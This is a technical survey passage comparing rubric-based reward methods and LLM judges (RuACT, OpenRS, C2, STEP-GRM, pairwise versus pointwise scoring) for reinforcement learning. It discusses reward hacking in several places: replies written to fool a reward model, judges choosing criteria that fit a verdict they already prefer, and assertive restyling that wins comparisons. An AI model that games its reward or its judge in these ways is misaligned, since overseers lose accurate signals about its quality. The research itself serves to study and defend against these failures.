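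### Criteria that every reply passes or fails

Even a sensible criterion may not change the policy, because GRPO cancels out any credit that all the replies in a group share. If every reply to Sam used his name, the criterion for using it would have no effect at any weight.

*RuACT* (2026) measured how often this happens. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, all eight replies passed a criterion in 35.7% of cases and all eight failed it in 25.2%. About three-fifths of the rubric therefore contributed nothing to a typical update.

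A criterion that every reply passes is still useful, since it counts again as soon as one reply fails it. But it may be too coarse to detect differences between the replies. In *RuACT*'s tests, a separate judge found differences in quality on 71% of the criteria that all replies had passed. For criteria that all replies failed, the policy often had the ability but didn't use it. Adding such a criterion to the prompt raised the pass rate from 1.1% to 91.3%.

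*RuACT* treats the two cases differently. It splits a criterion that every reply passes into finer ones and keeps those that some replies pass and others fail. The original criterion keeps half its weight, and the finer ones share the other half. If every reply acknowledged Sam's disappointment, a single finer criterion might require a reply to mention the practice he had put in. A reply that met only the original criterion would earn half the weight, and one that met both would earn all of it.

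When every reply fails the same criteria, the method adds up to three of them to the prompt of a frozen copy of the policy and samples a guided reply. If this reply outscores all the ordinary ones, training moves the policy's token probabilities towards those of the guided copy. The policy's own prompt doesn't include the added criteria, so the policy has to learn to meet them unprompted.

Across four medical and science benchmarks, the average score was 52.8% before training, 56.5% after ordinary GRPO and 59.1% with *RuACT*. A simpler fix is to discard groups whose replies all have the same total reward and sample new ones. On the two medical benchmarks, this averaged 47.8%, compared with 48.2% for *RuACT* and 45.6% for ordinary GRPO.

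Rewards that separate more pairs of replies don't always rank them better. With the finer criteria, the rewards ranked replies the same way as an independent judge 60.8% of the time, up from 57.7%. When *RuACT* shuffled the finer criteria, the rewards separated even more pairs, but agreement fell to 53.6%.

The only evidence from dialogue is a side test on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat benchmark. The medically trained 4B policy scored 8.64 out of 10 on the first turn and 7.88 on the second, compared with 8.31 and 7.60 before training. *RuACT* gives no MT-Bench score for ordinary GRPO, so the gain may not come from the changes to the rubrics.

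### Mistakes in applying the rubric

Even a complete and discriminating rubric is open to reward hacking if the judge applies it badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's role. Where a criterion has a definite answer, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the reply, without seeing the target, so it can't copy it. A program then compares the value with the target. A judge scores the remaining criteria 0, 0.5 or 1.

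The method also stops minor successes from making up for a serious failure. If a reply fails an essential criterion, its reward becomes 0, so the reply recommending 780 mEq of bicarbonate would get 0 instead of 0.51. The rule is harsh in Sam's case because, with length as an essential criterion, C's reward drops from 1/3 to 0 and training discourages C exactly as much as D.

Yu and colleagues worked with questions about images, not dialogue. Training raised the share of criteria their reward model judged correctly from 71.7% to 95.0%. Each reply had about three criteria, and the trained model judged all of them correctly for 87.3% of replies. If errors were independent, a model with 95.0% accuracy per criterion would get a ten-criterion rubric entirely right only 60% of the time.

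A reward model that is accurate on ordinary replies can also have weaknesses that a policy could exploit. The team wrote 250 replies designed to fool the reward model, which wrongly gave credit in 18.0% of checks on them. Without the program, the rate rose to 21.2%, although accuracy on ordinary replies was slightly higher, at 95.3%. Showing the model the target answers raised the rate to 22.4%.

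In policy training, the full method beat rewards for correct final answers on all three training sets, with average scores of 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 against 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The team picked each run's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks it reports, which may inflate both methods' scores. It also didn't train a policy on ordinary rubric rewards without these safeguards, so the gain could come from the rubrics rather than the safeguards. For Sam's conversation, a program could count the sentences and look for his name, but the judge would still have to assess the warmth.

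## Open Rubric System: comparing two responses criterion by criterion

A rubric written before training can leave out the quality that makes one reply better than another, as Sam's rubric leaves out warmth. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the judge read two replies, write criteria for them, and then compare the replies on each criterion. Several of them had worked on Writing-Zero, but the Open Rubric System (OpenRS) doesn't use the 0-to-10 scores that Writing-Zero's judge gives.

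### From a guideline to a reward

The judge is a language model with no special training. It follows a guideline called a meta-rubric, which specifies what kinds of criteria to write, which to put first and which failures to treat as unacceptable. The general version includes remembering instructions from earlier turns and acknowledging the user's feelings, both of which apply to Sam's conversation.

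For each pair of replies, the judge works through four steps:

1. It analyses the request and lists red lines, such as safety rules, key facts and instructions that a reply must not break.
2. It picks out one to five decisive differences between the replies.
3. It writes weighted criteria based on those differences.
4. It gives a verdict on each criterion, from −2 if the first reply is much worse to 2 if it is much better.

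The system then averages the verdicts outside the judge. For replies i and j,

s_ij = (w_1·v_1 + … + w_K·v_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

where v_k is the verdict on criterion k and w_k is its weight. The judge compares each pair in both orders. If the two results name different winners, the pair counts as "Same".

To improve the meta-rubric, the team had one model propose edits and a larger one judge about 2,000 response pairs with each edited version. The search kept the four versions that agreed best with human preferences. For particular domains, people review the judge's errors and approve further edits.

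OpenRS handles hard constraints in two ways. If one reply crosses a red line and the other doesn't, the judge's prompt requires a verdict of ±100 instead of the usual maximum of 2. Programs can also check constraints such as word counts, and their results enter the training reward directly:

R_i = s_i,ref + γ × (φ_1 + … + φ_C)

Each φ is +1 if the reply meets a constraint and −1 if it doesn't, and γ sets how much the constraints count. The reference is a random sample from the policy's current group, as in BRPO.

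### A against C

Suppose the judge compares Sam's replies A and C and writes five criteria. Positive verdicts favour A.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to two sentences | 2 | +2 | +4 |
| Acknowledges Sam's disappointment | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Reassures him about his driving | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Offers to keep talking | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Gives a practical next step | 1 | +2 | +2 |
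| Total | 8 | | −2 |

The score is −2/8 = −0.25, so C wins even though it breaks the limit. If the judge treats the limit as a red line, the first verdict becomes +100, the score rises to 24.25, and A wins.

The weighted result also depends on how finely the judge divides the differences into criteria. Three of the five criteria concern comfort. If the judge merged them into one criterion with a weight of 2 and a verdict of −2, the score would be +2/5 = 0.4, and A would win without any veto.

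A program that counts sentences gives a third outcome. With A as the reference, C scores 0.25 and A scores 0 against itself. C fails the sentence check, which lowers its reward to 0.25 − γ, while A passes and gets γ. A therefore has the higher reward whenever γ is above 0.125.

The veto could keep the policy from learning much from the other criteria during training. Suppose A is the reference and gets 0, B gets −0.5 for being cold, and C and D get −24 for breaking the limit. GRPO would turn these rewards into advantages of 1.02, 0.98, −1.00 and −1.00, so the policy would learn to be brief but would learn almost nothing about warmth. The paper's formula restricts verdicts to between −2 and 2 but its prompt allows ±100, and the paper doesn't specify whether training caps them.

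### How much the comparison adds

With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, OpenRS averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks of recorded preferences, compared with 84.3% for the best scalar model. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, OpenRS averaged 82.6%, compared with 77.6% for a scalar model built on the same Qwen3 model, but it scored lower than the scalar model on two of the four benchmarks. It did especially badly on precise instruction following, scoring 26.9% against the scalar model's 49.1%. The large judge scored 73.5% on the same task, so a small judge may be a poor choice for enforcing Sam's limit.

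The treatment of ties may inflate these averages. The 8B judge scored 92.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge favors substance over style, while calling 15.1% of pairs "Same". If ties counted as errors, its score could not exceed 84.9%. If ties earned half credit, it would have to judge nearly all the remaining pairs correctly to reach 92.4%. The published figure therefore seems to exclude most ties, whereas a scalar model has to rank every pair.

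We can learn more about the design of OpenRS by comparing its versions. The table shows their accuracy with the large judge on RewardBench v2 and on a set of Chinese user preferences.

| Version | RewardBench v2 | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| No separate step for describing differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Each reply scored alone | 86.1 | 76.2 |
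| Original meta-rubric, before the search | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Comparison beat absolute scoring by 4.6 and 6.1 points under the same general guideline. Refining the guideline mattered slightly more.

Jia and colleagues also trained an in-house policy with three rewards. Its average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a scalar reward model, 69.4 with OpenRS scoring each reply alone and 71.3 with full OpenRS. Nearly three-quarters of full OpenRS's gain over the scalar model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. The score rose from 54.8 to 59.0 on IFScale, which tests following many instructions, but fell from 82.2 to 81.2 on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding. These results are no evidence that the method would make replies to Sam more understanding.

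Samples from the same policy are also harder to tell apart than benchmark replies. During training, the share of pairs judged "Same" rose from about 30% to 45% by step 70. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each training step.

### One criterion at a time

OpenRS combines all its criteria in every comparison, whereas *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts training with one general criterion, such as a clear plot, and adds another every 100 steps. The judge, a frozen copy of the original policy, compares every pair of samples, as in *RRC*'s group wins, but separately under each active criterion. A sample's reward on a criterion is the share of the other samples it beats.

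The newest criterion receives half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. This weighting schedule is meant to keep the policy from exploiting any one criterion. When the team trained policies on single criteria, scores on those criteria kept rising, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

A win rate suits graded qualities better than pass-or-fail rules. Suppose the first criterion for Sam's replies is warmth, and the judge ranks them C, A, B, D. The second is the length limit, which A and B both meet. If the judge has to name a winner and picks B because it is shorter, the order becomes B, A, C, D. With equal weights, A, B and C then all score 0.67, because B got credit for being shorter than A when Sam only asked for replies within the limit.

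The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction. They tested comparisons and the schedule separately. The table gives win rates against the untrained model on FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| Comparisons | 69.6 | 73.9 |

Comparisons helped in both columns, while the schedule helped only when combined with comparisons. The schedule's effect is less certain because each evaluation used only 40 pairs of stories, judged seven times each, and three other orders of the criteria gave win rates of 73.9, 79.6 and 81.0. Adding a KL penalty, which StepFun's audio models use, cut the win rate to 50.5.

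Three professional annotators preferred the trained policy to the original in 70.5% of comparisons. They did not compare it with a policy trained on absolute scores, so the evidence for using comparisons instead of absolute scores comes from model judges.

The advantage of comparison nearly disappeared on medical conversations. When criteria were added in stages, comparisons raised the HealthBench score by 14.60% and absolute scores raised it by 13.40%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to score without a comparison than a story's plot is. If so, comparison should help more with Sam's need for comfort than with his length limit. Comparison takes a lot of compute, though, because eight samples form 28 pairs, and judging each pair on 13 criteria would require 364 verdicts per prompt.

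### Do rubrics make pairwise verdicts more accurate?

Both systems assume that criteria help a judge compare replies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with commercial models in *OpenRubrics*. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the preferred reply 64.9% of the time on average when judging directly, and 71.3% when GPT-4.1 mini first wrote a rubric. Accuracy on precise instructions rose from 13.2% to 42.5%, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Part of the overall gain may come from consulting a second model.

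The team also trained its own rubric writer and judge, together called Rubric-RM, from Qwen3-8B. To make the training data, the team gave a language model a prompt, two replies and the recorded preference. The model turned the user's explicit requirements into hard rules and wrote principles for less definite qualities. The team kept a rubric only if a judge using it reproduced the recorded preference.

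Rubric-RM averaged 68.5%. The same base model averaged 58.9% when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training, and the best competing model of similar size averaged 61.7%. The training clearly helped, but the comparison omits Qwen3-8B judging directly without a rubric, so the rubric's own contribution is unknown.

In one test case that closely resembles Sam's, a user asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two rival judges choose the longer reply for its imagery. Rubric-RM treats the length limit as a "gatekeeper", a rule to check before anything else, and chooses the shorter reply.

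Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea with Rubric-ARM in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Rubric-ARM's rubric writer receives only the prompt. Training alternates between improving the judge and improving the rubric writer, holding the other fixed. Each receives a reward when the judge's verdict matches the recorded preference. During policy training, the judge compares each sample with a reference response in both orders. The sample's reward is 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it wins neither.

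The paper reports an average gain of 4.7% on reward-model benchmarks. But *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rubric-ARM averaged 72.2% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, while the older Rubric-RM averaged 76.3%. Most of the difference came from safety questions. Neither result shows which method is better in general.

### Rubrics that mislead the judge

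Rubrics can improve verdicts on average even when some of them make verdicts worse. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two judges to reason about pairs of replies, then gave them rubrics written by the judges' own base models. Most rubrics barely changed the judges' confidence. The researchers then had GPT-5 grade several rubrics per prompt and studied 300 prompts that had at least one good and one bad rubric.

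| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B judge | Qwen3-8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Bad rubrics pushed both judges' accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The benefit of good rubrics comes partly from how they were selected. GPT-5 graded rubrics on how well they separated the preferred reply from the rejected one, which is possible only when the preference is already known.

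The remedy, C2, teaches the judge to reject a bad rubric. The method samples 16 rubrics for each training pair and measures how each one changes the judge's margin:

m(r) = log P(correct reply | r) − log P(wrong reply | r)

C2 counts a rubric as helpful if its margin is positive and higher than the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if its margin is negative and lower than the margin without one. A rubric writer learns to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge learns to label a rubric before using it. If the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without one. Whether a rubric is used therefore depends on the judge's label, rather than on the prompt as in StepFun's system.

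| Method, average over four benchmarks | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge without rubrics | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| The same judge with self-written rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |
| The same judge with rubrics from a 32B model | 70.4% | 78.4% |

C2 beat the rubric-free judge with both Qwen3 and Tulu3. The claim that it matches rubrics from a model four times larger holds only for Qwen3. With Tulu3, the larger model's rubrics were still 12 points better.

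Kawabata and Sugawara also used the judges' preferences to train policies with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected replies without giving each sample a reward. For Tulu3, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.0% with C2 and 19.0% with the ordinary judge. For Qwen3, it was 40.9% with C2 and 38.2% with the ordinary judge.

All these gains come from generated rubrics. Human-written ones might be better, which could be tested with *RubricBench* (2026), a set of 1,147 pairs of replies with expert rubrics. The experts wrote the criteria from the instruction alone, so the replies couldn't influence them. In the HealthBench training experiment described earlier, human-written rubrics did no better than model-written ones based on reference answers, but the judge in that experiment scored each reply separately instead of comparing two.

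### Criteria written to fit a verdict

The judge in OpenRS, like the one in Writing-Zero, could choose criteria that suit a reply it already prefers. If it prefers C, it can write three criteria about comfort and one about length, as in the table above, and the evaluation would still look thorough.

OpenRS tries to prevent this by asking the judge for red lines and neutral descriptions of the differences first, and by calculating the result outside the judge. But both replies are in the judge's input from the start, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it may still form an implicit preference. Reversing the order of the replies can expose a preference for the first position, but not a consistent preference for warmer replies.

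*OpenRubrics* runs a greater risk of training on rubrics that merely justify the recorded preference, because the model writing them is told which reply won. Its filter removes rubrics that don't reproduce that preference, but a clever justification would still pass. Rubric-ARM avoids the problem by writing criteria without the replies, and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) imposes the same condition on every rubric writer it compares. The OpenRS ablation suggests that this condition lowers accuracy, which fell by 4.5 and 6.8 points when the judge wrote criteria from the prompt alone.

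*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) offers a compromise in which the criteria still come from known preferences, but from those on training pairs rather than on the pair being judged. It uses a model to identify what distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones across many training pairs, and collects the resulting criteria in a shared bank. For a new pair, a judge marks whether each reply meets a criterion and which reply is better on it.

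Chen and colleagues' judge, STEP-GRM, reads two replies, writes criteria, names a winner or a tie on each one, and then gives a final preference. If training rewards only the final preference, the judge can choose a winner first and fill in the rest to match. Chen and colleagues measured this problem directly.

The remedy is a second model, called a probe, which receives the two replies and a single criterion. It never sees the other criteria or the judge's final preference, and it stays frozen while the judge trains. The judge's reward is

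reward = 1.0 × (1 if the final preference is correct) + 1.0 × (share of criterion verdicts that match the probe) + 0.2 × format reward

A judge that picks A on every criterion to support a final choice of A now loses credit on each criterion where the probe gives a different result. STEP-GRM also learns from reference rubrics during training, which guide its choice of criteria. It judges new pairs without these rubrics or the probe.

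The team tested the judges on HelpSteer3 pairs against evaluations based on written human feedback.

| Training | Correct final preference | Correct criterion verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example evaluations | 72.75% | 58.62% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final preference only | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56% | 56.45% |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15% | 63.37% |
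| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 65.75% |

Rewarding only the final preference made the judge better at choosing replies but worse at explaining its choices. With the probe, both improved, though about a third of the criterion verdicts were still wrong. A language model converted the human feedback into reference evaluations, so these figures also depend on that model's accuracy.

The probe checks the verdict on each criterion but not the selection of criteria. In the comparison of A and C, C would still win because of the three criteria about comfort, even if every verdict were correct. Reference rubrics give some guidance on which criteria to include, but they come from another language model's evaluations, and the team kept only the evaluations that agreed with the recorded preference.

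## Experiments that ask the same judge for scores and for comparisons

StepFun expects a judge to do better at comparing replies than at scoring each one alone, and the OpenRS results support this. But OpenRS also has the judge write criteria for each pair. A simpler test is to give one judge the same replies in both formats and check both sets of verdicts against the same reference.

### 7,000 pairs judged both ways

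Landesberg (2026) ran this test with GPT-5 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and Llama models wrote the replies. For absolute scoring, GPT-5 gave each reply a whole number from 0 to 100. For pairwise judgment, it read both replies and either chose one or declared a tie. A reference score between 0 and 1 represented each reply's true quality.

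| | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when the judge named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement when a tie counts as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery measures how much of the possible gain from choosing well the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

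Each quality is an average over all prompts. To see how ties affect the result, suppose Sam's replies A, C, B and D have reference scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. A random choice scores 0.65 on average, and the best choice scores 0.9. A judge that picks C recovers 60% of the difference between them. If the judge gives A, B and C the same top score, the system chooses among them at random and recovers 47% on average. If all four replies tie, it recovers 0% on average.

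Ties account for most of GPT-5's poor result with scores. On 3,662 pairs, it gave both replies the same score although the reference preferred one of them. When it compared the replies in those pairs, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently tell many of them apart. When scoring, it could use any whole number up to 100 but used only about 20 of them.

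The instructions also contributed to the difference in ties. In the pairwise comparisons, GPT-5 was told to choose a winner unless the replies were truly indistinguishable. When scoring, it saw only one of the replies at a time, so it could not be told to separate them.

Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 contain an ordinary reply and a deliberately unhelpful one. Landesberg notes that these easy pairs inflate recovery, but they don't explain the difference between the formats. If GPT-5 got all 500 right in both formats, removing them would lower the agreement rates in the third row from 60.5% and 80.6% to about 57% and 79%.

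The reference scores are a more serious limitation. Landesberg uses the scores that came with the dataset as given. If a language model produced them, some of GPT-5's agreement with them could reflect preferences that models share.

### Why a good correlation can hide bad choices

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset, but a judge can correlate well and still misrank replies to the same question. Suppose two replies to an easy question have true qualities of 0.92 and 0.88, and the judge scores them 88 and 92. Two replies to a hard question have qualities of 0.42 and 0.38, and the judge scores them 38 and 42. The correlation over all four replies is 0.99 because the judge scores both replies to the easy question much higher, yet it prefers the worse reply to each question.

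Landesberg separates the two abilities by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores before calculating the correlation. On 5,000 prompts with four replies each, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. The scores picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance, and recovery was 21.0%. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference.

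GRPO also subtracts the mean score for each prompt, so the policy learns only from score differences between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg suggests that a judge that ranks those responses poorly would make policy training noisier or slower, but did not train a policy to test this.

Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful replies to the benchmark, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the ordinary replies apart.

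The choice of judge can matter as much as the format. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's absolute scores recovered 69.4% of the possible gain and Llama 3.3 70B's recovered 18.6%. GPT-5.2 did better with scores than GPT-5 did with comparisons, though it chose among four replies instead of two.

### Choosing among four replies

The advantage of comparison is less certain when a judge has to pick the best of four replies. In a small test, Landesberg evaluated four absolute scores per prompt against all six pairwise comparisons. A further simulation used only four of the comparisons so that both formats would use about as many tokens. The table gives recovery.

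| Judge | Prompts | Four scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Scores did better than comparisons with both judges and used less than half as many tokens as the full set of comparisons. But both judges did better with four comparisons than with six, and discarding evidence shouldn't help, so chance may account for differences of this size. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% on the 40 prompts but only 21.0% on the 5,000, so the 40 prompts were either unrepresentative or part of a different set-up.

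A larger test, on 3,741 prompts, suggests the opposite. Adding up each reply's wins raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, though Landesberg calls this result exploratory because hardly any of the prompts had all six comparisons.

Most of the replies in these tests came from different models or from the same model under different instructions, whereas GRPO compares samples from one policy. A pilot came closer to GRPO's setup by having Llama 3.3 70B write four replies to each of 24 prompts, which GPT-4.1-mini then scored. The scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with a stronger judge's, but GPT-4.1-mini gave both replies the same score in 69.4% of pairs and recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. Landesberg didn't repeat the pilot with comparisons.

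### Finer scores without a second reply

A judge can produce fewer ties without comparing responses if its score is the probability-weighted average of the scores it might write, instead of the most likely one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives response B a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the average is 8.4 for A and 7.6 for B.

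In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this on a nine-point scale, using the same judges for scores and comparisons. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with known preferences. A tie counts as half right, and each figure is the better of two runs, one with written reasoning and one without.

| Judge | One reply, most likely score | One reply, average score | Both replies scored together, average | Winner chosen, average |
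|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.0 | 63.9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

Averaging helped every judge. GPT-4o was still most accurate when it chose the better of two replies, but the three smaller judges did best when they scored each reply alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be more capable to make use of two replies at once. All four models are old, so the size at which comparison becomes more accurate than scoring may have changed.

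Here too, the average scores often ranked pairs correctly when the most likely scores tied. Without written reasoning, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and its average scores ranked 69% of those pairs correctly. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17%, and its averages ranked 72% of those correctly.

Written reasoning often made the averages less useful because it pushed most of the probability onto one score. It has the same effect on the letter probabilities that *RRC* replaces with win counts. When a model's probabilities aren't available, a developer can average repeated scores instead. Landesberg sampled five scores per reply on 500 prompts, which reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

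### Rewriting the losing reply

Comparing replies makes small differences visible, including some that shouldn't affect the verdict. To address this, Jeong, Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a judge reason about each reply separately before comparing the replies. Their later paper *The Comparative Trap* argues that comparison amplifies the biases a judge already has.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested both formats by having a model rewrite replies in three ways: to be more assertive, to be wordier and more complex, or to be more agreeable and flattering. They instructed the model to leave the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes.

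The experiments used two sets of prompts. The first came from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge chose between two existing replies, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing reply, and the judge evaluated the pair again. A flip means the rewritten loser won. The second set has 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a required number of paragraphs. For this set, the team changed only the style of replies that already followed every instruction, so a judge looking at formatting should have declared a tie.

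The judges either scored each reply from 1 to 7 or chose the better of two, with ties allowed. For the comparisons, the team showed the judges each pair in both orders and combined the results. The flip rates below are averages over the three kinds of rewriting.

| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, comparisons | Ties on equally good replies, scores | Ties on equally good replies, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
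| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and scores in about 9%.

The formatting test is more convincing than the MT-Bench test, because a program could check that both replies followed the instructions. In the MT-Bench test, the prompt for the flattering version asked for an encouraging and supportive reply, and that tone may be a real improvement. If o3-mini rewrote Sam's cold reply B that way, the result might look a lot like A, in which case a judge should change its verdict. Some of the 35% may therefore be reasonable responses to better replies.

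A scale that produces many ties also has an advantage in this kind of test. If a rewrite slightly improves the judge's assessment of a reply, its score on a seven-point scale may not change. This keeps an irrelevant change in tone from affecting the score, but it would also hide a small improvement that the user would notice.

A further experiment avoids this objection. The team compared a reply that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made only the faulty reply more assertive. This made the two large judges choose the faulty reply much more often in direct comparisons, especially when it broke one or two instructions, but their accuracy hardly changed when they scored the replies separately. The scores still ranked the replies correctly, so here they did more than hide an irrelevant difference.

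Tripathi and colleagues made the replies of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive, then recalculated the rankings with Llama 3.3 70B as judge. The models climbed sharply when the ranking used comparisons and moved less when it used scores. A policy could learn to use assertiveness in the same way during training, though the experiment only rewrote finished replies and did not train a model.

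### Repeating the same judgment

A judge may also change its verdict when the replies haven't changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this on 29 tasks with two small, older models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each task, the judges compared a GPT-4o-mini reply with a GPT-4o reply 50 times and scored each reply from 1 to 10, also 50 times.

The flip rate is the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one:

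flip rate = 1 − (number of times the most common verdict appears / number of repeats)

If A wins 43 of 50 comparisons, the flip rate is 14%. The average flip rate across both judges was 13.6%, but the median task had a rate of only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. About a quarter of the tasks had flip rates above 20%. One reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

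The replies' average scores, meanwhile, differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can create winners where there is little evidence of a difference in quality. That probably describes the unstable tasks, but the stable ones can also be explained by a lack of room in the scores to show which reply was better, since the replies averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge that picks the same reply 48 times out of 50 is responding to something in that reply, whether quality or a feature that shouldn't count.

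Single scores weren't reliable either. Repeated scores for the same reply had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. Since the average gap between replies was only 0.19 to 0.36 points, scoring each reply once would put the higher-rated one ahead only about 59% to 66% of the time, if we treat the scores as continuous. A single comparison matched the majority of 50 comparisons 86.6% of the time. These percentages measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest that scores are more repeatable than comparisons.

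At temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Majority voting also helped, but slowly. Three votes matched the 50-vote verdict about 90% of the time, and 95% agreement required 11 votes. For tasks with flip rates of 10% or more, 90% agreement required 15 votes.

A judge's answers can be consistent and still depend on which model is judging and how its instructions are worded. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

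### Position bias

Some of the flips may come from the order of the replies, which Yagubyan randomised between repeats. A judge that always chose the first reply would have a flip rate near 50%. GPT-4o-mini favoured reply A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan attributes to position. But A is also the label for GPT-4o-mini's own reply, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the model may have preferred its own work.

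*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B as a generative reward model on RewardBench and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right reply in both orders. Its accuracy fell from 78.6% under the ordinary test to 69.7%. If the judge's accuracy is about 78.6% in each order, the position of the replies decided the verdict on about 18% of pairs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on labelled preferences barely reduced this share, to about 17% by the same calculation. Liang and colleagues' own method reduced it to about 12%. For each pair, the judge samples eight evaluations, and the method combines their verdicts with its conclusions from earlier rounds of training. It treats the result as the correct answer, in place of a human label. A verdict that matches this answer gets a reward of 1, and matching evaluations get a small bonus if their written reasoning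 resembles the others'. The team did use human labels to remove pairs that the judge always got right.

The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, but the benefit depends on how developers combine the results. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of beating C when A comes first, and a 45% chance when C comes first. If the developer records only the winner of each run, A and C win once each and the pair is a tie. If the developer averages the probabilities instead, A wins with a 67.5% chance of being better.

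When Wang and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B's most likely verdict for each order of the two responses and then combined the verdicts, its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7%. Accuracy rose to 73.1% when they combined the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict. Rubric-ARM and OpenRS discard these probabilities when they treat contradictory verdicts as a draw.

Absolute scoring can also show position bias when the judge reads a list describing each possible score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated and reversed this list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. With five options, an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time, while Gemma 3 27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B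 chose each position close to 20% of the time.

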